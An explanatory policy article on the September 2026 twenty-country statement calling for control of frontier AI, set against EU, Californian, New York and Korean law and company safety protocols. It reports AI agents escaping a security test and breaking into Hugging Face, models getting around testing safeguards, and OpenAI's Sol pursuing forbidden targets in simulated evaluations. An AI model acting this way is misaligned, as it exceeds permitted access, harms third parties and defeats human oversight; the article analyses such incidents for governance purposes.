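# What the September 2026 twenty-country AI statement asks of companies and governments

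## What the statement says, who signed it and what force it has

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* is a joint political statement about the most powerful artificial intelligence systems. Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, launched it on 21 September 2026. Leaders or foreign ministers of eighteen other countries also signed it, as did the President of the European Commission. Støre meant to press the matter at the United Nations General Assembly in New York, where heads of state and government were gathering that week.

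The launch text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), consists of a short preamble and three numbered calls. Boiled down, they are these:

1. Companies should write transparent safety protocols, test their models before release and let independent evaluators examine them.
2. Governments and regional organisations should work on common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and see to it that every region can draw on expertise and evaluation.
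3. UN member states should look into creating an international institution for AI.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In late 2026, these are the systems behind products such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. A model's *developer* is the company that trains it. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do (such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a bank's software), what it tends to do (such as cheating when nobody seems to be watching) or what a determined user can make it do. *Pre-deployment testing* is evaluation completed before users get the model.

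"Deployment" is ambiguous here. Developers often use a new model inside the company, to write code or run experiments, well before any customer sees it, and they may never release some models. This is called *internal deployment*. A rule about testing "before deployment" requires tests before this internal use only if the rule counts it as deployment.

The initiative came together fast. In the second week of September, Evan Hubinger, a team leader and researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI was, by personal estimate, more than 10 percent likely to kill everyone within the next decade. More than 1,000 AI workers in the United States signed an appeal to slow down, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business also gave warnings. Støre told the Norwegian news agency NTB that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had announced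 that they were losing control of what they made (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026). By then he was already in close contact with colleagues abroad, including Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, a Wall Street Journal article by Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), reports that Støre texted Carney and got a reply within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in."

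### The wording, clause by clause

The signatories justify the statement in the preamble by writing that capable AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real-world systems without permission. This is almost certainly an allusion to July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The signatories also cite warnings from scientists and executives. They then state the principle behind the title, that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", and add that people must develop and use it in line with international law. They want to do this without widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, a condition that probably matters more to Kenya than to Germany.

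The statement does not demand that AI development slow down, which may surprise anyone who followed the September warnings. Its three calls include no pause, no limit on the size of models and no licence requirement for developers. Støre did say at the launch that development must go at a pace that lets people keep control, a remark included in the accompanying press release, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026).

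The call to companies is a single sentence with three demands packed into it.

It begins with "transparent safety protocols". A safety protocol (many companies say "safety framework") is a developer's written set of rules for finding, measuring and reducing severe risks from its models. It is unclear whether "transparent" means only that a company should publish its protocol, or also that outsiders should be able to see whether the company follows it. The difference matters in practice because a company can publish an admirable protocol and ignore it.

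The signatories next ask for protocols "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", which makes testing part of the protocols rather than a separate demand. Taken literally, the testing is mandatory because the company has written it into its own rules, much as a firm might make safety boots mandatory in its own factory. Most readers will take "mandatory" to mean a legal requirement, and the news agency AFP did too. Its report, The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), describes the leaders as urging "binding safety measures", although the word "binding" does not appear in the statement. It is also unclear whether "mandatory" covers the independent evaluation or only the testing. In the Finnish press release, the adjective most naturally applies to testing alone.

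The statement also doesn't specify which kind of deployment it means. If it means public release, a developer could run an untested model inside the company for months and still comply. That would be odd, because the preamble is about systems evading testing safeguards, which can happen before any customer uses the model.

The remaining demand on companies is independent evaluation, with "qualified evaluators granted sufficient access to assess risks". To be worth having, independent evaluation must be done by people who do not work for the developer and whose findings the developer does not control. Their access can range from typing questions into the finished product, as any customer can, to using a version of the model without its safeguards, reading its reasoning, going through internal records and interviewing staff. Because access has to be sufficient to assess risks, the most limited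 kind looks ruled out for at least some of them. An evaluator confined to the finished product would have a hard time saying what the model might do once somebody had removed its safeguards. But who judges whether access is sufficient? If the developer does, it decides how closely others may examine it. It is also unclear who counts as "qualified", since the text has no accrediting body, list of evaluators or minimum standard of competence.

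The Finnish press release adds independent *auditing*, which is not in the English text. An evaluator tests a model, whereas an auditor usually checks whether a company has kept to its rules. Without an auditor, outsiders must rely on the company's own account of whether it follows its safety protocol.

The call to governments and regional organisations, such as the European Union, also contains three demands. It asks them to "further develop and coordinate common standards", which implies that some standards already exist. Under a common standard, a test result from Singapore should mean the same thing in Ottawa, and a developer should not face different tests in each country. The signatories do not name any standard they want others to adopt.

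They also want governments to strengthen transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents". It is unclear what counts as "serious". A death caused by an AI system surely would. It is much less clear whether the term covers a model that broke out of its test environment, did no damage and resumed its task, though that may be the most valuable report for anyone trying to learn from near misses. "Shared" is vague too. Companies might report to their own governments, which would pass the reports on to one another, or everyone might file with a single register. The text does not say whether the public would see any of the reports.

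The last demand on governments is to ensure that countries in all regions have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". "Ensure" is the strongest verb in the three calls, and it applies to what may well be their most expensive item. Testing a frontier model takes specialists and computing power that most states do not have. The signatories do not say who would pay, or whether a country without its own laboratory should build one or rely on another's results. If it relies on another's results, it matters a good deal who has to trust them.

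The statement's call to UN member states is more tentative. It asks them to build on existing international mechanisms and "explore" creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This does not commit them to founding one. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as the ability to design biological weapons, at which stricter measures are meant to start. The thresholds apply to AI models, but *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026), published by the broadcaster NRK, reproduced a Norwegian summary in which the institution would summon states that cross them. The idea of such an institution was already in circulation. Carney has proposed a global "technology stability" body, as Zeff and colleagues report, and *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight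 body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) noted the resemblance to a global body that Anthropic had proposed.

The statement's title uses the word "frontier", but the signatories never define it. The call to companies omits the word and refers simply to "companies", so only the title and preamble show that the leaders do not mean every firm with a chatbot. A legislator would have to specify which models count as frontier. One common method is a *compute threshold*, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. Training computation is easy to measure but only an indirect indicator of how dangerous a model is. A threshold based on capability would track the danger better, but someone would have to test the model to find out whether the duty to test it applies.

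### The signatories and the absentees

The number of countries varies from report to report, and part of the reason is arithmetic. The launch list has 22 names. Two of them, Stubb and Prime Minister Petteri Orpo, are Finnish, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as President of the European Commission. That leaves 20 countries, and the Finnish press release accordingly speaks of 22 leaders from 20 countries:

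- in Europe, Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland, Spain and Moldova;
- elsewhere, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

Bahrain, Türkiye and the Emirates signed through their foreign ministers, the other seventeen through a president or head of government.

A day later the figure was 21. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission, using the version the Dutch government published on 22 September, and The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) gives the same number. One more country may have signed overnight, or someone may have subtracted von der Leyen from the 22 names and overlooked that Finland had signed twice. By 24 September the count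 was 22. Any total needs a date because the statement "remains open for endorsement" by leaders of other countries.

Eight of the European Union's 27 members are on the launch list. France is the most conspicuous absence. Two days after the launch, Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted that Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and Ireland had signed but France had not, and cautioned that a missing signature is not the same as opposition. That seems right, since in the days around the launch Emmanuel Macron, the French president, was discussing AI regulation with Carney on the islands of St Pierre and Miquelon, off Newfoundland, and his government was pressing the UN Security Council to take up AI and security. On 9 November the Élysée issued its own text, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), but backing that separate document does not put France on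 the Norwegian and Finnish list.

Britain, Japan, India and South Korea were also missing at the launch. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency, so Britain too may have preferred its own process.

The most important absences are the United States and China. American companies build the strongest models and Chinese companies build the best models that anyone can download, so the call to companies applies mainly to firms whose home governments did not join the statement. Washington rejected "global control" of AI during the General Assembly, according to Digi24's *SUA resping „controlul global” al inteligenței artificiale* (2026), but China was not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). So China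 could presumably accept some version of the call to UN member states, while the United States would find that call the most objectionable of the three.

### What "mandatory" can mean in a political statement

The statement creates no legal duty for anyone. Its operative words are "call for". The signatories do not "undertake" or "agree" to do anything, and the text has no clause on ratification, entry into force or disputes. They had the authority to conclude a treaty, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers do so for their state without special authorisation. Støre's office calls the text an *opprop* in Norwegian, and the Finnish title from Stubb's office calls it a *vetoomus*. Both words mean an appeal.

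It is even clearer that the statement doesn't bind companies, since none signed it. A duty to test models before release would need a lawmaker with authority over the developer, a penalty for skipping the test and a start date, and the signatories name none of these. Their call to governments covers standards, transparency and access, and at most implies legislation. The word "mandatory", which made the headlines, therefore describes something the signatories want, but they don't say who should create it.

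The statement binds the governments that signed it hardly more than it binds the companies. A signatory that did nothing about incident reporting would not break international law. The only sanction would be the embarrassment of having to explain its inaction at home and to the other signatories.

On the day of the launch, Torgeir Micaelsen, Norway's minister for digitalisation, was asked on NRK what an appeal would change. Micaelsen more or less conceded that it would change little, but said there was little choice except to use every diplomatic and political means available, because a few companies in a few countries do the most advanced research. This is a fair description of Norway's position, since a Norwegian law could do little by itself about a laboratory in San Francisco.

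Some of the signatories have more legal power over AI developers. Von der Leyen heads the institution that enforces the European Union's AI Act, which applies to developers anywhere in the world if they put their models on the European market. In the United States, whose federal government did not take part, California had already passed a law on frontier developers a year before the leaders met in New York.

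## The laws that already covered frontier developers

By 21 September 2026, developers of the most advanced models already had legal duties in the European Union, California and South Korea. New York and Illinois had also enacted laws. The table summarises all of these except Illinois's, which is covered below, as they stood on the day of the statement. An "operation" is a single step of arithmetic during training, and 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros.

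| Law | What triggers it | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Status on 21 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, chapter on general-purpose models | Putting a general-purpose model on the EU market; extra duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
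| California's SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations; more duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Attorney general, alongside a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Enacted, starts on 1 January 2027 |
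| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Safety duties from 10^26 operations, subject to further criteria | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (roughly $20,000) | In force since 22 January 2026, with no fines for at least the first year |

### Who falls under each law

The EU AI Act has the widest scope. It is a regulation, so it applies directly in all 27 member states, and it covers any company (a "provider") that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. The bar for counting as general-purpose is low. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines start from 10^23 operations and an ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. Providers must keep certain documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material.

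A much smaller group of models carries what the Act calls systemic risk, which means a risk of large-scale harm, for instance through biological weapons, cyberattacks or a loss of human control. Developers of these models, which are the ones the signatories had in mind, have additional safety duties. Developers of open-source models may be exempt from some of the basic duties, but not if their models carry systemic risk.

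The European Commission's *Article 51* classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It can amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware have made it obsolete. A developer above the threshold may contest the presumption, but must show from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

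Developers can show they meet all these duties by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Kroet (2025) reported three weeks later that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. In September 2026 the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one relevant to systemic risk. Meta had refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation. No well-known Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, was on the list.

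Meta must still comply with the Act even though it refused to sign the Code. A company that hasn't signed has to prove by other means that it complies, which is more work. It also gives up a possible advantage if it is fined, because the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount.

California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) covers far fewer companies. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties. Only large frontier developers face the civil penalty, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A start-up that trains such a model but has less revenue would therefore have duties under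 the law but face no civil penalty for breaching them.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, aligned the law's thresholds with California's, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and set the law to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers therefore did not yet have to comply with it when the leaders met at the United Nations.

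Illinois had joined the other two states by 3 September 2026. On that day the three laws' lead sponsors described them in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) as the strongest frontier safety laws that American states had enacted so far. The Illinois law, though enacted, may well have been due to take effect in the new year too, because the state's general rule is that a bill passed before June takes effect on 1 January of the following year unless its text sets another date.

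The sponsors of the three state laws didn't think the laws were enough. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, so they asked the frontier companies to negotiate a joint framework for pacing development that third parties could verify. That goes further than the leaders' statement, which doesn't call for a slowdown. Congress could still override all three state laws.

South Korea's AI Basic Act imposes safety duties for systems trained with at least 10^26 operations that also meet criteria on how advanced and how risky they are. Most of the act covers other matters, including support for the country's AI industry and rules for AI in sensitive fields such as health care. The law applies to foreign companies whose activities affect Korean users. Its penalties are very small, and the ministry can fine a company over a breach of the safety duties only if the company ignores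 a corrective order.

The maximum penalties for a large developer differ greatly. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. California's attorney general could seek $1 million per violation, and would need several hundred violations to reach a sum comparable to the EU's. The Korean maximum is 30 million won, or about $20,000.

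### A model between the two compute thresholds

The tenfold gap between the European and the Californian threshold is easiest to see with an example. Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, on 21 trillion tokens, the word fragments that make up its training text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

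6 × (4×10^11) × (2.1×10^13) ≈ 5×10^25 operations

A model trained with 5 × 10^25 floating-point operations is at five times the EU's compute threshold and half of California's. If its developer offers it in Europe, the EU AI Act presumes that it poses systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission and take on the additional safety duties unless it can rebut the presumption. California's law does not count it as a frontier model, and it also falls below the thresholds in New York and South Korea.

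The company may soon exceed California's threshold. SB 53 counts the original training run plus later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good answers or completed tasks. If the company uses another 6×10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.1×10^26, which is above the threshold.

Models of roughly this size are not unusual. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had used under 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of the Claude models' training compute had typically been too high.

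If so, California's definition of a frontier model excludes some models at the actual frontier. Anthropic very probably remains under SB 53, because "most" suggests that some of its models exceeded 10^26 operations, and one such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer. But several of the law's duties apply to individual models, so California could not make Anthropic publish the SB 53 disclosures for a Claude model below that threshold, though Anthropic may well publish them voluntarily.

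The European rules handle this better because their threshold is ten times lower than California's, and the Commission can designate a very capable model that falls below even 10^25. California's attorney general has no such power, so the legislature would have to change the definition. The legislators did foresee the problem, since SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend updates.

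The drawback of lowering California's threshold to 10^25 is that cheaper computing lets more companies reach that level each year, including many whose models are well behind the frontier. This would probably be manageable in California, because its revenue test would still spare small companies the heaviest duties. The EU's duties on systemic risk have no revenue test, so the low threshold burdens small developers more there, and the right to contest the presumption matters more.

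Kaplan's remark about public estimates means that outsiders cannot reliably tell which models any law of this kind covers. A journalist or rival company relying on published estimates would have wrongly thought that SB 53 covered some Claude models. The authorities need the developer's own count and a way to check it. In the EU, the developer has to notify the Commission, which can then demand the underlying figures.

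Compute is still useful as a trigger because a developer knows roughly how much a model will use before training starts. A compute threshold seems sensible as a first filter when paired with a power to add models that fall below it. California and New York have no such power, so they rely entirely on a fixed number to identify dangerous models, and that number becomes less reliable as training becomes more efficient.

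### What the Commission can do since August 2026

Developers had to comply with the EU chapter from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. In the meantime the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, received information from developers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. The Commission says these dialogues are still its first choice, and that it will use its formal powers when they are not enough.

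The mildest of those powers, under Article 91 of the Act, is to demand documents and information. Under Article 92 the Commission can evaluate a model, or have others do so, and the developer must give it access. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds of measures it can request: steps to comply with the Act's basic obligations, steps to reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, and restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Before requesting any of these, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission can then make binding.

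A developer that breaks the rules, intentionally or through negligence, risks the maximum fine of 3% or €15 million. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, it runs the same risk if it ignores a request for information, gives a misleading or incomplete answer, refuses access to a model or fails to carry out a requested measure. A company with a safe model could therefore still face a very large fine for a careless reply. Before it decides, the Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and hear its side, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

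The power to recall a model has attracted the most attention. On 11 September 2026, ten days before the leaders' statement, a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents with OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Act was now "fully enforced" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously raised this possibility publicly over specific incidents, and judged a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable. For a model that runs on the developer's own computers, a recall would presumably mean cutting off customers in the EU. It is much less clear how anyone could recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

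Delays elsewhere in the AI Act have caused some confusion about whether these powers apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to 2027 and 2028. It did not change the powers over general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted while the amendment was still under negotiation that the delay would not directly affect those powers.

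Staffing is a more serious worry. Lawfare's article cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for enforcement and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions some outside help, from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. An understaffed office will probably also depend on tips, and the same document describes a confidential tool through which people who work with AI developers can report violations, and a separate channel for companies that build products on someone else's model.

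### The first information requests

The Commission used its new powers within weeks, though accounts differ on the date. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that the AI Office sent the first requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the EU authorities, so this date probably comes from someone who saw the letters. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", and developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their safety duties.

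On 26 August Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. The Commission confirmed the requests at its midday press briefing on 1 September, as TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) recounts, and the news spread more widely, for example through Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Some accounts date the requests to 29 August or 1 September, but neither date can be right because Virkkunen had already spoken about them on 26 August.

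One set of requests concerned safety and security at some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright, in particular the training data summaries that many developers had published with little detail or not at all. Reports that the Commission questioned more than 30 companies about safety seem to have combined the two sets.

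It is less clear whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients in August. Virkkunen said that the Commission had not written to every developer, because it was already in close dialogue with some. Cornelißen noted that by mid-September the Commission had still not said whether either company had received a formal request. On 14 October, Euronews reported that both had. According to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary on Bot Mutiny, a site that follows incidents with AI agents, the AI Office sent the requests after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. These requests may have been a later round, which would fit what Virkkunen said in August.

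Virkkunen discussed the requests at a summit in Dublin and repeated the leaders' sentence about human direction, oversight and control. By then the Commission was treating the statement's principle and the enforcement of the AI Act as parts of the same policy. Legal experts disagreed, however, about whether the Act applies to the incidents. One likely reason is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the agent that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a test. But one could argue that the duty to manage systemic risk is of little use if it begins only at release.

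According to Euractiv, the Commission would send a second request to a company that ignored the first, and could fine the company if it ignored that one too. At the time of the leaders' statement, the EU had the strongest powers over frontier developers of any jurisdiction in the table, but had used them only to request information.

### Which signatories have binding law

The twenty countries on the launch list of the President of the Republic of Finland stand in very different positions:

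- Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain belong to the EU, so the AI Act applies there directly.
- Iceland and Norway are outside the EU but take over much of its law through the European Economic Area (EEA).
- Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates appear to have no frontier law of their own.

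The Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so even the eight EU members cannot enforce them themselves. Germany, for example, could not use this chapter to fine OpenAI. The eight governments can press the Commission to act and pay for enough staff for it to do so.

Norway started the initiative, so its own legal position is slightly awkward. An EU regulation takes effect in Norway and Iceland only after a joint committee has added it to the EEA Agreement and the two countries have put it into national law. The Norwegian government sent out a draft AI law for consultation in the summer of 2025, but neither country appears to have completed both steps by the time of the statement. Norwegians probably get much of the regulation's benefit anyway, since a developer is unlikely to build a less safe model for a market of five and a half million people. But Støre's government would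 have no legal means of its own to make a developer answer questions.

Half of the signatories are in the third group, though some of them have other rules on AI. Kazakhstan has had a general AI law since January 2026, and Canada came close to passing one before its bill lapsed in January 2025, but neither text was a frontier law like California's. Moldova and Türkiye are candidates for EU membership and would have to adopt the AI Act on joining, which could take many years. South Korea has a national law with a compute threshold but was not on the launch list. A regulator in Kenya or Australia who wanted to know how OpenAI guards its models against theft would have to ask the company, without the legal power to require an answer, or ask EU regulators what they had learned.

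## Published safety protocols

The leaders' first demand on companies is for "transparent safety protocols". Most of the leading American developers, including OpenAI, already publish theirs, so a regulator in Kenya or Australia could read them. It is less clear how much these protocols restrain the companies that wrote them.

### From a threshold to a release

A safety protocol is a set of if-then rules. The developer names the severe risks it wants to guard against and sets a capability threshold for each. It then chooses tests to show whether a model has reached the threshold, lists the safeguards such a model needs, and says who decides whether those safeguards are good enough.

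Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) has four thresholds. One covers AI that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For such models, Anthropic promises filters against dangerous requests, exemptions only for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft. Anthropic does not fix the tests in advance, because it cannot yet say in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final decision. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision afterwards, and need to approve it only if the case for it rests largely on the risk that other developers' models pose anyway.

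OpenAI's protocol, the Preparedness Framework, had its hardest test in the summer of 2026, with a model called Astra. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the two capability levels in the April 2025 version. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open new ones. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

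On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the training data contained some of the answers, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws that became public more recently. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In tests led by human experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

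On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical, its first model at that level. The safeguards had to cover both misuse by people and unauthorized actions by the model. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also simulated the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in. Without its production safeguards, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of those tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI added monitoring that can stop a task midway and at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It then judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) dates the model's release to 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

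The protocol clearly had some effect, since OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. But the most important step was judging whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, as the framework requires. The framework gives no refusal rate or other figure that would count as sufficient, and OpenAI did not say in its 1 September account who made this judgement. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had pointed out that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. Sixteen months later, OpenAI seems to have worked out much of that response in a few weeks, after it had already built the model.

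### From the Seoul promises to legal duties

Anthropic published the first protocol of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

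Twelve of the twenty companies that signed the voluntary commitments have published safety protocols. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. The signers not listed include IBM, Samsung, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now Z.ai. Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework in June 2026. Because the commitments were voluntary, nobody could penalise them for this.

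Legislators then built on the companies' own documents. California Legislature's *SB 53* obliges a large frontier developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. In it the developer must describe how it:

- draws on national and international standards and industry best practice;
- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assesses whether a model has reached them;
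- applies safeguards, and reviews them before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- uses third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
- protects the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft and tampering;
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- manages the risks of internal use, including a model that gets around oversight;
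- puts these processes into practice through internal governance, and decides when to update the framework.

The framework has to cover "catastrophic" risks. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few ways, such as through a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. A framework that ignored fraud or election interference could still comply.

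A developer must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The basic version includes details such as the release date, intended uses, and restrictions on use. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* also notes a duty to send the state's Office of Emergency Services rolling summaries of internal risk assessments, covering risks from internal use.

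The European *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks developers that sign it for more analysis but much less publication. Each developer's safety framework must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It must state when the company will run extra evaluations, which levels of risk it accepts and why, and what safeguards each level requires. The company must also estimate when it will reach the next level, and say who inside the company is responsible for each risk and whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions.

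For each model, the company writes a separate report that describes the model and its behaviour, documents the risk assessment and safeguards, and includes any reports from outside evaluators. The report must also explain why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold.

Developers send both documents to the AI Office, and normally send the model report by the time the model reaches the European market. The public may get only summaries, and only so far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. In an example framework for an imaginary developer, METR (2025) shortened this duty to publishing summaries "as necessary".

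### Who should be able to read it

A Californian framework is thus mainly for the public, while a European one is mainly for a regulator. The leaders' word "transparent" would fit either, or a third arrangement in which a company shows the full document only to the outside evaluators who test its models.

The best argument for full publication is that it lets employees, journalists, investors and other outsiders compare what a company does with what it promised. These outsiders include governments with no legal power over the developer, as is the case for most of the signatories. Publication also matters to rivals. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' safety measures in certain circumstances, but only if it has strong evidence that all of those competitors can contain catastrophic risk. It can hardly get that evidence if they keep their protocols secret.

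Companies have the strongest case for withholding details that an attacker could use. A precise description of a filter helps people get past it, and an account of how a model nearly helped someone make a pathogen may be dangerous. Published test questions also lose their value once they appear in training data, which is why OpenAI had to build a new test for Astra. Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold information. Anthropic allows itself to redact parts of its risk reports to protect trade secrets, as well as for legal compliance, public safety and privacy. SB 53 also permits redactions for trade secrets.

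These arguments mostly apply to different parts of a protocol. Attackers gain little from knowing a company's thresholds, who can stop a release, or what standard the safeguards must meet, so the company can publish those parts in full. It can give the test questions, filter settings and security arrangements to a regulator or evaluator instead. Trade secrets are harder to handle, because readers can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing.

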